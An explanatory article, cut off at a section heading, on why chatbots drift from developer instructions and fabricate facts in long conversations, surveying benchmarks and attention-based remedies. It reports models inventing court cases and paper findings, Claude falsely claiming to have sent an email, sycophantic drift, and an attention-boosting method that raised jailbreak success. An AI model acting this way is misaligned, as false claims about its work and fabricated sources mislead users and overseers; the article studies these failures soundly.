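# Anti-drift instructions and strict guidelines against fabrication in long chatbot conversations

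## What drift, fabrication and anti-drift instructions are

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by continuing a text one fragment at a time. It normally works under instructions that its developer wrote before the conversation began. In a long conversation, the model can gradually stop following those instructions, which researchers call drift. It can also fabricate, which means stating something unsupported as fact, such as describing a court case that never took place. Most research papers call this hallucination. Developers and users try to prevent both failures with text alone, by giving the model anti-drift instructions and strict guidelines on handling facts, and sometimes repeating these rules as the conversation grows.

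Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two instructed chatbots talk to each other to test developers' long-held assumption that instructions would hold for a whole conversation. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both popular models at the time, drifted significantly within eight rounds. Complaints have continued with much stronger models. The French news site 24matins' *Même avec un abonnement payant, ChatGPT peut encore vous raconter n'importe quoi* (2026) describes ChatGPT on GPT-6 as still inventing sources and forgetting instructions in long conversations, even for paying subscribers. Parvez (2026), in *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, correctly lists made-up sources and lost instructions as separate items, though people often treat them as one problem.

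### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model does not remember a conversation, though it may seem to on screen. It rereads the whole conversation for every reply. *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used software for language models, explains that the software joins all the messages into a single prompt. Markers show where each party's message starts and ends, but Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that the prompt is still one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

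The system prompt holds the developer's instructions. It usually comes first, and the user usually does not see it. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, which simulates a session in the coding tool Claude Code, a 4,200-token system prompt loads before anything else, hidden from the user.

A short conversation in Anthropic's *Working with messages* shows how the input grows. The first request contains a greeting to Claude, Anthropic's model, and counts as 12 input tokens. To ask a second question, the developer's program sends the greeting again, followed by Claude's answer and the new question, which together count as 30 tokens. Developers can also write replies that Claude never gave and submit them as Claude's own. The transcript is the model's only record of the conversation, and a case that it invents in one reply becomes part of the input for the next request.

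OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless". Its servers can store the history so that developers need not resend it, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time. When a developer links a new request to a stored response, the instructions from the earlier request do not carry over, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*. If the developer doesn't resend them, the model answers the second question without the rule, which looks like very fast drift.

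The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account at once. The system prompt, messages, attached documents and reply all count toward this limit, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. The largest windows on Anthropic's list hold a million tokens. Applications may send less than the full history, and Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to select the relevant part for each call.

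The model has only the prompt and what it learned in training, unless a memory feature adds something. ChatGPT's memory feature stores things like a user's interests, preferences and long-term projects, according to BGR's *4 Uncomfortable Truths About Using ChatGPT*. It doesn't solve the problem of lost instructions, which 24matins still lists among ChatGPT's weak points even with the feature available.

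### Two failures in one chatbot

For example, a legal-advice chatbot for tenants might be instructed in its system prompt to use only the documents supplied, a lease and a housing statute, and to say so when they do not settle a question. Anthropic's developer guide *Reduce hallucinations* calls the first half of that rule "external knowledge restriction". A turn here is one question and its answer, though many studies count every message separately. At turn 3, the tenant asks about the deposit, and the chatbot answers from the lease. At turn 20, the tenant asks whether any court has struck down a clause like the one on repairs, and the chatbot cites a case that does not exist, complete with court and year.

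The prompt contained the same rule, word for word, both times, but the text around it had changed. If the rule takes 40 tokens and each turn adds 400, then, not counting the documents, the rule makes up almost 5% of the text before the third question and about 0.5% of the text before the twentieth. This dilution is one possible explanation for why models stray, along with fading attention to early text.

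Drift is a model's gradual departure from instructions, a goal or a persona (an assigned character) that it had kept to earlier. A chatbot drifts if it follows a rule at turn 3 but has slipped away from it by turn 20. Ignoring the rule from the first answer would be disobedience instead. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes "context drift" in much the same way and distinguishes it from factual hallucination. One of its examples is a summarizer that slowly loses the tone the user asked for. Other papers use the terms instruction drift, task drift or persona drift, and they also measure different things.

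Dongre and colleagues measure a distance. At each turn *t* they take the probabilities *q*ₜ that the model under test gives to possible next tokens, and the probabilities *p*ₜ that a reference model gives. The reference is GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal in its prompt. They then compute

*D*ₜ = *D*_KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they part. A high value means that the model no longer writes as GPT-4.1 would. It does not tell anyone which rule the model broke, or whether anything it wrote was false. *StateWise* (2026) counts rules instead. Across 240 conversations Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, honoured 89% of the rules in force at its first reply and 65% at its eighth. That is easier to interpret, but it too is a measure of drift and not of fabrication.

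Some apparent drift may be the model following a later message instead of its earlier instructions. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested whether models keep to a brief over six turns of developing ideas, and acknowledges that part of the effect may be adaptation to the latest message. Dongre and colleagues build such a conflict into one of their tests. The model is first told to write three bullet points in a formal academic tone, and later messages ask for something more conversational, with personal anecdotes. If the tenant writes at turn 12, "forget the lease, what do courts usually do?", a chatbot that answers does what the user asked but breaks the developer's rule. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether the user was entitled to lift the rule, and in the legal chatbot the user was not.

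A chatbot can fabricate without any conversation history. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Claude, when asked to summarise a paper Illingworth had written, said the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Nothing in Illingworth's account suggests that Claude had stopped following an earlier instruction.

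*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models for invented claims in conversations about law, medicine, research and code. It counts an output as hallucinated when neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in the conversation support it, and it excludes reasoning errors and stale training data. By this definition, a citation can fail because the source does not exist, like the tenant's court case, or because the source does not contain what the model attributes to it. In one of the paper's examples, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and said it covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. The second kind of error is harder to catch, because a reader who looks up the source will find that it exists.

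Models also claim to have done things they haven't. Anthropic's *Claude is producing links that don’t work* warns customers that Claude may say it has sent an email when it has no access to email.

The legal chatbot can drift, fabricate or do both:

| What the chatbot does at turn 20 | Drift? | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns chatty, after nineteen formal answers as instructed | Yes | No |
| Cites a real case that it learned in training and that is not in the documents | Yes | No |
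| Cites an invented case | Yes | Yes |
| Quotes a clause that the lease does not contain | Arguable | Yes |
| Guesses a filing deadline, under a system prompt with no rule against guessing | No | Yes |

In the misquoted lease example, the chatbot kept to the supplied documents in form but made up their content, so a rule about which sources to use does not fully address the problem. The chatty answer is close to what some drift studies measure. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on long coding sessions and found drift concentrated in how models presented themselves and in register, meaning tone and level of formality. A model can change a good deal in those respects without inventing anything.

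Drift and fabrication overlap when a chatbot drifts from the rule against guessing. Even then, it may not fabricate right away. A chatbot that has stopped confining itself to the lease may cite real cases for a while, and invent one only when its knowledge runs out. The overlap also makes the two failures hard to measure separately. Fan and colleagues argue that a test which asks a model to stick to a given text measures instruction-following as much as any tendency to invent. AgentWiki's *Instruction inconsistency hallucination* goes further and classifies breaking an instruction as a type of hallucination, so the chatty answer would count as one even if every word of it were true.

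### A family of practices

"Anti-drift instructions" and "strict handling guidelines" describe a family of practices rather than a standard method. Dongre and colleagues write about goal reminders. *ContextEcho* has an "A-anchor", an exchange of about 78 tokens that the researchers insert once, just before the task. The website Mythos offers an "Anti-Hallucination Protocol" for any language model. To interpret a claim that such instructions do or don't work, a reader needs to know the instruction's wording, when the model receives it, and whether it is still in the context window when the model replies.

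The wording may concern general behaviour ("stay formal") or facts. A handling guideline concerns facts and covers what the model should do with a fact, a source or a gap. For a press release, Anthropic's guide has Claude find a direct quotation in the documents for each claim, delete any claim that has none, and leave empty square brackets in its place. The protocol on Mythos requires the model to label whatever it cannot verify. Readers who have the documents can check the quotations, but the labels are only as reliable as the model's judgement of its own certainty. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* cautions that its techniques reduce hallucinations without eliminating them.

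The simplest choice is to state the rule once, at the start of the conversation. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested other timings in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, where models played students with ADHD in conversations of 28 messages, fourteen from each side. In some conversations, the program intervened after messages 8, 16 and 24. In others, it intervened only when ratings by four LLM judges, language models that score another model's answers, showed that the persona had slipped past a threshold. The program used either a reminder, which began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt" and added one sentence about continuing in character, or reinjection, which repeated the entire persona description. Liu, Zheng and colleagues address a problem closer to fabrication, and are concerned that unsupported premises pile up over a conversation. Their paper, *A Prompt-Masked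 Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, compares periodic grounding prompts with a single instruction and with none over twelve turns.

An instruction can also drop out of the text the model sees. *Context Length*, a guide from the London School of Economics, gives the example of a model that can handle 2,000 words and a user whose opening prompt takes 500. Once the chat reaches 2,100 words, the model no longer sees the first 100 words of the prompt. If "use only the supplied documents" was among them, the chatbot no longer has that rule. Some applications drop the oldest text in this way, and others use compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary that may not preserve the rule. Leins and colleagues' interventions were short-lived by design, since the program showed each one to the model for a single reply and then removed it. Losing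 older text matters more for a reminder than for reinjection, because a reminder that points to the system prompt is useless once that prompt is gone, while reinjection repeats the rule itself.

A rule can also lose its influence while it is still in the context window. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models' fidelity to a role fell in dialogues that stayed well below the limits of their context windows. In *SEQUOR* (2026), adherence declined over 50 turns even when the model had only one rule to follow, given in the first turn. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, models broke rules although the largest conversation filled only 6.3% of the window. All three papers measured drift, and their results make it hard to attribute drift to missing text alone.

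Instructions differ from three other remedies, which developers often combine with them. Retraining changes the model itself. *StateWise* first tried a system prompt that made Llama write out the current rules before each answer, and turned to retraining after the prompt worsened every measure. Retrieval adds documents from a database or the web to the prompt, which gives the legal chatbot real cases to cite but does not ensure that it reports them correctly. Separate checking passes the finished answer to another program. Fan and colleagues used an LLM judge that looked up the cited sources and compared them with the model's claims.

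## Why fabrication can increase as a conversation grows

A long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fabricate, even if no single answer becomes less reliable. If the tenants' chatbot fabricated in 5% of its answers, and each answer were independent of the others, the chance of at least one fabrication by turn 20 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But the answers are not independent, because each one becomes part of the next prompt. The rate per answer can also rise if the model reuses an earlier mistake as a premise for later answers, which is called error propagation.

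### From one false claim to several

Suppose the chatbot cites its invented case on repairs clauses at turn 20, and the tenant asks at turn 21 whether the same ruling covers deposits. The case now appears in the prompt twice, in the chatbot's answer and in the tenant's question, and nothing marks it as unsupported. In ordinary text, an account of a ruling usually follows a question about it, so the model writes one and invents the court's reasoning about deposits. At turn 22, the tenant asks for a letter to the landlord, and the chatbot bases it on both fabricated points.

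The chatbot's rule to use only the supplied documents doesn't clearly forbid those last two steps, because it doesn't explicitly exclude the chatbot's own answers as a source.

A study by Fan and colleagues may help explain the first false claim. They asked several models 350 short questions, some about obscure things and some about things that don't exist. On artworks and research papers, models were more likely to abstain when the item was made up than when it was real but little known. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while a made-up item leaves none. A local ruling on repairs clauses would be obscure in this way, so a model may guess when answering the tenant's question.

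### Fabrication over three turns

The same researchers' main benchmark, HalluHard, measures fabrication directly. It has 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three question-and-answer turns. Every question, including the follow-ups, comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

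Outside coding, the LLM judge checks individual claims against the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions in each of these three domains and sampled five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model in each domain. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge's labels matched those of human annotators 97% of the time on whether a source existed and 88% on whether it supported the claim.

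Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate, at 30%, compared with 60% without search. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, had a rate of 38% with search and 54% without. The small GPT-5-nano had the highest rate, at 85%. The tests also covered GPT-5, two smaller Claude 4.5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.7. All these models came out in 2025, and newer models did better than older ones in the same family, so current models would probably have lower rates.

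The judge's standard was strict, so these high numbers include many embellishments of real sources. In the legal domain, a claim failed if it gave the wrong year for a real case or if the source only partly supported its description. On research questions, 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims without search failed because of the reference itself, and 84% failed on content. Search lowered those figures to 7% and 30%, removing most of the invented references but leaving a good deal of misreported content.

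In law, research and medicine, the rate rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes. They looked for signs of this in the research conversations, where between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references in first answers appeared again later, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 without thinking reused the largest share, 34 of 166, while Claude Opus 4.5 reused 10 of 256.

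That is evidence of error propagation, but it's hard to know how much of the rise it explains. Most wrong references never reappeared, but the count misses cases where a model built on a false claim without citing the same source again. The questions also changed between turns. In the legal conversations, the simulated user had instructions to ask something "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles", and a more specific question may be harder to answer without inventing details.

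In coding conversations, by contrast, the rate fell over the turns. Here the judge assessed whole answers and counted any that contained a nonexistent package, import or function call. The conversations often started with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function or speeding up one query. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to this narrowing, since a smaller problem leaves less room for plausible but wrong code. Whether a later turn is riskier therefore depends on what the user asks for and what the earlier answers left in the conversation.

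### Length or errors in the history

In HalluHard, conversations grow longer and accumulate errors at the same time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *KnowMT-Bench*. Their benchmark has 801 questions on finance, law and medicine, each placed at the end of a conversation of two to five question-and-answer turns. The model under test writes all the earlier answers itself. An automated pipeline scores only the final answer, comparing it with a list of facts a good answer must contain.

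The hallucination score combines two proportions. Let *p* be the share of statements in the answer that contradict the reference answer, and *r* the share of required facts that the answer contradicts. For each question the score is

*S*ₕ = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*),

and the benchmark averages it over all questions. Most models scored worse at the end of a conversation than when they answered the same question alone, though the difference could be small. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the score rose from 3.5% to 3.8%.

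Chen and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by comparing conversations with different numbers of turns, and by having Qwen-2.5-7B answer the final question with different amounts of the earlier conversation in the prompt. Longer histories made answers wordier, with more tokens per correct fact. Factual accuracy fell slightly, and hallucination did not clearly depend on length.

The contents of the history made more difference. For 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier answers with human-written answers backed by evidence. The model's final answers then contained more correct facts and fewer contradictions than in the ordinary conversations. They were also better than when the model received only the final question, so an accurate history can help.

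In the opposite experiment, the researchers took 85 questions that GPT-4o could answer well on its own and changed only the turn before the final question. They planted either correct but unrelated information, an unrelated error, or an error related to the question. Accuracy was lower and hallucination higher with unrelated errors than with correct information, and related errors had by far the worst results. GPT-4o's original answers to these questions contained no contradictions, so the hallucination score could only stay level or rise from that baseline. This doesn't bias the comparison between the three kinds of planted material, because the questions were the same each time.

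These planted errors show that a false claim in the history can cause further false claims, but not how often this happens naturally. Chen and colleagues also looked at ordinary variation in answers that models wrote themselves, and found a correlation of 0.25 between hallucination in the earlier turns and in the final one, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. The correlation is large enough to take seriously, but many errors in final answers must have other causes.

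Five turns is also short for a conversation. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tested conversations of up to 21 turns, using 999 questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions. The models could answer yes, no or "I don't know". Each question came either alone or at the end of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural confirmations, related topics, made-up terms, or made-up terms plus attempts to steer the model toward the wrong answer. The study measures factual errors and abstention, not drift, and a wrong "yes" is a less elaborate fabrication than an invented court case.

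Longer conversations often helped. For Phi-4-mini, correct answers became more likely relative to wrong ones as the conversation grew, regardless of its content. DeepSeek-LLM-7B was right only 14% of the time when given only the question, and its accuracy improved with length in every condition except the misleading one, where it did not change significantly.

Qwen2.5-7B had the best score on single questions, with 72% correct, but it was the only model that became less accurate and said "I don't know" less often as misleading conversations grew longer. This pattern is dangerous because a user would see more wrong answers and fewer signs of doubt. The model's single-question score would not have revealed the problem. All three models are small, and Neergaard and colleagues could not afford to test commercial ones, so the result is best read as a warning against assuming that length affects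 every model in the same way.

### Long documents without a conversation

The evidence from conversations, taken alone, makes a fairly strong case against length itself, but the evidence from long documents, which a chatbot's prompt often contains too, is different. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in experiments that used 172 billion tokens.

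Roig used templates to turn a database of invented entities and facts into documents. Because the database contained every fact in the documents, a program could grade the answers without an LLM judge. Some questions were about entities that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document omitted. The correct response was to say that the information was missing, and the fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong.

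The rate rose for most models as the documents grew. Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more at the longer length. Eleven models also received 200,000 tokens, and all of them fabricated more there than at 32,000. These are some of the rates, each at the randomness setting that produced the least fabrication:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
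|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16% | 10% | 47% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7% | 14% | 70% |

GLM 4.7 improved at 128,000 tokens before it collapsed, so a test at a moderate length would not have predicted the collapse. A model that is good at finding information can also still fabricate answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 90% of the questions on single documents, but it fabricated answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer.

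Newer models do much better on a similar test. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, has 204 questions about figures that are missing from a document, with long texts at the beginning, middle and end of the context window. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 97%, GLM-5.1 (a successor to the GLM models in the table) 87%, and Claude Opus 4.8 81%. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, had a perfect score. These averages don't show whether fabrication still rises with length, and the questions differ from Roig's, but they suggest that rates like GLM 4.6's are no longer typical.

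Roig's findings need not contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because the two studies varied different things. Chen and colleagues lengthened a model's own chat history, up to five turns, which would normally amount to thousands of tokens. Roig lengthened the supplied documents, from 32,000 tokens upward, with no earlier conversation from which a model could carry over errors. A model could easily cope with five turns of its own answers and still fail to determine that a name appears nowhere in 200,000 tokens of documents.

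KnowMT-Bench and Roig also asked different kinds of question. Every question in KnowMT-Bench has an answer, and its hallucination score counts only statements that contradict the reference. If a model invents a court case that the reference doesn't mention, the score may not change. Roig's trap questions have no answer, so any specific reply is fabricated. To abstain correctly, a model has to rule out the whole collection, and a larger collection contains more near matches that it could mistake for the missing item. These near matches are a plausible explanation of the rise, though Roig did not isolate their effect.

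The tenants' chatbot needs a different check for each risk. When the lease is two pages and the conversation is long, the chatbot's earlier answers are the more likely source of errors. But it could invent a provision in its first answer if it has to work from hundreds of pages of housing law.

### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

A conversation can also go wrong because the model guesses what the user wants. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied this by taking tasks that models handle well and revealing the details gradually. The paper measured whether models completed the tasks correctly and did not directly measure drift or fabrication. Its results still bear on fabrication, because an unstated assumption can persist in a conversation in the same way as a false fact.

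In one of their problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs. Jay makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt in an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours. In the gradual version, the user first asks how long it will take, then gives the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would fill the gap by assuming that snowballs don't melt, and its answer would be three hours. That answer stays in the prompt when the correction arrives.

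Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks covered code, database queries, calls to other software, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. A language model played the user and revealed at most one new piece of the instruction per turn. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received everything at once. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single list, so splitting the instruction was not itself the problem.

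Each model attempted each task ten times, so the researchers could separate ability from consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by only about 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task on a good run, but the outcome depended heavily on how the conversation went. Minimizing the randomness of the output didn't solve this, because small differences in early replies still sent conversations in different directions.

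In the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer during the first fifth of the turns had an average score of 31, compared with 64 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. Models that answered early could try again at every later turn, and the scoring counted their best attempt, so they did worse despite having more chances. However, the models were not made to wait, so the conversations in which they did may have differed in other ways.

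Later attempts also tended to be longer. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, the first attempt was about as long as a normal answer, and each new attempt added to it. The final answers in the four tasks were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. The models seemed to patch their old solution when a fresh one would have been better. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected details from the middle.

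None of this required a very long conversation. Most tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens, and in a separate test GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable once the information was split across two messages. Neergaard and colleagues rightly object that such results don't establish an effect of length. The results point instead to an effect of committing to an answer too early.

An obvious remedy is to repeat what the user said. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, gives scores on four of the tasks for two ways of doing this. "Recap" adds a final message that restates all the user's requirements. "Snowball" restates all the earlier requirements at every turn, along with the new one.

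| How the model received the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradually | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Gradually, with Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Gradually, with Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both kinds of repetition helped, but neither came close to restoring the original performance. For GPT-4o, Snowball recovered about a fifth of the loss and Recap about half. Recap had an unfair advantage because its final message also stated that the model's earlier solutions were wrong. A real application wouldn't have that information and couldn't predict which message would be the last.

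After Recap, GPT-4o had every requirement in one message, as in the list condition, but it still scored 14 points lower. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which contained its wrong attempts. If forgetting the requirements were the whole problem, repeating them should have closed the gap.

### What an instruction would have to do

To stop a model from building on its own false claims, an instruction would have to tell it to check the source again and not to treat its earlier answers as a source. For the tenants' chatbot, it might read: "Before you rely on a case or clause from an earlier answer, find it again in the documents. If it isn't there, tell the user that the earlier answer was wrong." The second sentence matters because the user may already be relying on the claim. Asking only for citations is too weak. Fan and colleagues repeated that request with every question,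 and fabrication still rose in three of their four domains.

Such a check only works if the model has something to check against. Without documents or web search, it can rely only on what it learned in training, and it may well repeat the same fabrication. The instruction then has to be to abstain, or at least to warn that the claim is unverified.

To prevent early guesses, a rule should apply before the first answer. It could tell the model to ask for missing details, or to state its assumptions and rework the answer from scratch when a new message contradicts one. Laban and colleagues tried a milder hint in the system prompt, saying that the conversation would probably span several turns and lack details at first, and performance improved by about 1%. The hint didn't tell the model what to do, so a more specific rule might work better, but the result is a reason not to expect much from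 a general warning.

The chatbot also needs to check the user's claims. In the BoolQ conversations, the misleading content came from the user's messages, so a rule that covers only the model's own claims would not apply to it. If a tenant writes "since the court has banned these clauses", the chatbot should check that claim against the documents before agreeing.

Long documents pose a separate problem. A model may invent a provision that has no connection with anything said earlier, and a reminder about the conversation wouldn't prevent that. The model needs a rule to quote the passage that answers the question, and to say so if the documents contain no such passage.

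The weakness of all these instructions is that they add text to the prompt without removing the false claim. Chen and colleagues found that a sentence telling the model to rely mainly on its own knowledge barely reduced hallucination, whereas replacing the bad history with accurate answers clearly improved the results. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather their requirements into one message and start a new chat. This removes the model's wrong answers, but an invented case will carry over if the user copies it into that message.

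## Why models stop following instructions given at the start

The tenants' chatbot breaks its rule at turn 20 even though the rule is still in its prompt. The best-known explanation is that the rule gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Later experiments suggest that models also break rules because they imitate their own earlier replies and because they follow rules less reliably when there are more of them. Nearly all of these experiments measured drift, usually from easily checked rules about format and style, so they are only indirect evidence about fabrication.

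### How attention works

Attention is a calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For the current position, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*. For every token *i* in the text so far, it computes a key, *k*ᵢ, and a value, *v*ᵢ. The token's weight is

αᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the number of entries in each key. The product *q*·*k*ᵢ is large when the query and the key match well, and the division makes all the weights add up to 1. The model then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. It does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and again in every layer of the network.

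Because the weights add up to 1, each new token leaves less weight for the earlier ones. If all tokens matched the query equally well, a rule's share of the weight would equal its share of the text, which shrank about tenfold between turns 3 and 20 in the tenants' example. In practice, some tokens match better than others. A token whose score is 3 higher than another's after the division by √*d* gets about 20 times as much weight, so a model could in principle still give an early rule a lot of weight.

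### The attention-decay account

In 2024, Li and colleagues made attention the standard explanation of drift. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, with each copy sending one message per round. Each copy had its own system prompt from a set of 100, such as "Always reply in French". To test one copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French rule, the score was the probability that a language detector assigned to French.

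Across 200 conversations between two chatbots, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its own system prompt and began to follow the other chatbot's. It had never been given that prompt, so it could only have picked up the instructions from the other chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its score still fell by 10%.

The researchers then measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. They added up the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens to get its share of attention, π. In the attention head they plotted, π stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Dilution alone would have made π fall smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on a simplified model of the network, in which text the model writes stays close to the directions that the system prompt occupies in the space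 of internal representations, while a user's text introduces new directions.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share from π to π*ᵏ*, with *k* between 0 and 1. It multiplies the weight of each system prompt token by π*ᵏ*/π and the weight of every other token by (1 − π*ᵏ*)/(1 − π), so the weights still sum to 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the share for the rest of the conversation drops from 96% to 80%.

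A stronger boost made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the system prompt and a third method, which contrasts the model's predictions with and without the prompt. However, repetition worked better in the later rounds and split-softmax in the earlier ones. This doesn't quite fit the theory, since a remedy for attention decay should help most late in a conversation.

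Li and colleagues call attention decay a hypothesis and say they observed only that it occurs alongside drift. They measured attention decay and drift in models of different sizes, both now several generations old.

### What later work changed

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured more directly how a prompt fades. Xiang gave a model two prompts, sometimes differing by a single word, and followed each with the same human-written text. Any difference in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to predict the next token, could then come only from the prompts.

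The difference shrank roughly as *t*^(−α), where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt (this α is unrelated to the attention weights above). Beyond the first layers, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. When α is 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size each time *t* grows tenfold. In untrained networks of the same design, α was 0.2 to 0.5, so training seems to make the prompt's effect fade faster.

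Xiang's results support part of the earlier account. In small models, the fading stopped or reversed when Xiang added a bias toward the prompt that cancelled the dilution. But attention weights were a poor measure of how much information flows from the prompt. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of weight but contribute little, and the first token is often one of them. Li and colleagues counted the first token in the system prompt's share of attention, so that share may partly reflect a sink.

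Xiang also tried the bias in conversations. A boost that grew with the length of the text tended to improve adherence, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. If shrinking attention were the main cause of drift, a boost that offset the shrinkage should have worked better. The growing boost also made models echo the instruction in their answers.

*Rhea* (2025) attributes the decline to a combination of early errors that spread, instructions that get lost in the model's own output, and a shift of focus from general instructions to the latest topic. Leins and colleagues also mention sycophancy, because training rewards models for socially desirable replies, which can pull a model away from an awkward persona. Dongre and colleagues found that drift levels off, which suggests that the prompt's fading influence isn't the only cause.

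### Boosting attention to the instructions

Several methods now do roughly what split-softmax did. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. PASTA reduces the weight of everything except the instruction, in selected heads only. SpotLight acts on all heads and raises the instruction's share of attention whenever it falls below a target. The paper's own method, InstABoost, adds a constant *B* to the score of every instruction token in every head before the model computes the weights. This multiplies the instruction's weight relative to other text by *M* = *e*ᴮ. If an instruction had 4% of the attention, *M* = 5 would give it about 17%, and *M* = 19 about 44%.

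They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks. The figures are average success rates, as percentages:

| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as an AI persona | 86 | 89 | 79 | 93 |
| Expressing an emotion | 69 | 82 | 93 | 88 |
| Jailbreaking | 0 | 0 | 3 | 59 |
| Question answering | 63 | 56 | 58 | 63 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 64 | 58 | 58 | 62 |

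InstABoost helped most with jailbreaking, or getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent. This improves instruction following but hardly improves safety. InstABoost did not change performance on question answering, the type of task closest to factual accuracy, and the other two methods slightly reduced it.

Too much boosting takes attention away from other text the model needs. In one example, the instruction was to sound sad and the user asked for a definition of art. With SpotLight's target at 20%, the model gave a mournful definition. At 40%, it described its own deep sadness and did not discuss art. InstABoost still produced a relevant answer at *M* = 19, but Guardieiro and colleagues' theory predicts the same problem for any large enough boost. If the tenants' chatbot had a strong boost on "use only the supplied documents", it could pay less attention to those documents,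 including the lease, and might then misquote them.

These gains don't show that attention decay causes drift. Guardieiro and colleagues placed each instruction directly before a single question, so boosting helped even without a long conversation in which attention could decay. A convincing test would lower attention to the instruction at the start of a conversation to its usual level at turn 20, and check whether the model then drifts by the same amount. It would also restore the original level at turn 20 and check whether the drift disappears. Xiang's experiments with the growing boost come closest to the second half of this test, and their results didn't favour the simple account.

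Most developers also can't use boosting. It changes the model's internal computation while the model runs, which requires more access than sending text to a company's servers (*The Safety Operator*, 2026).

### The model's own replies as examples

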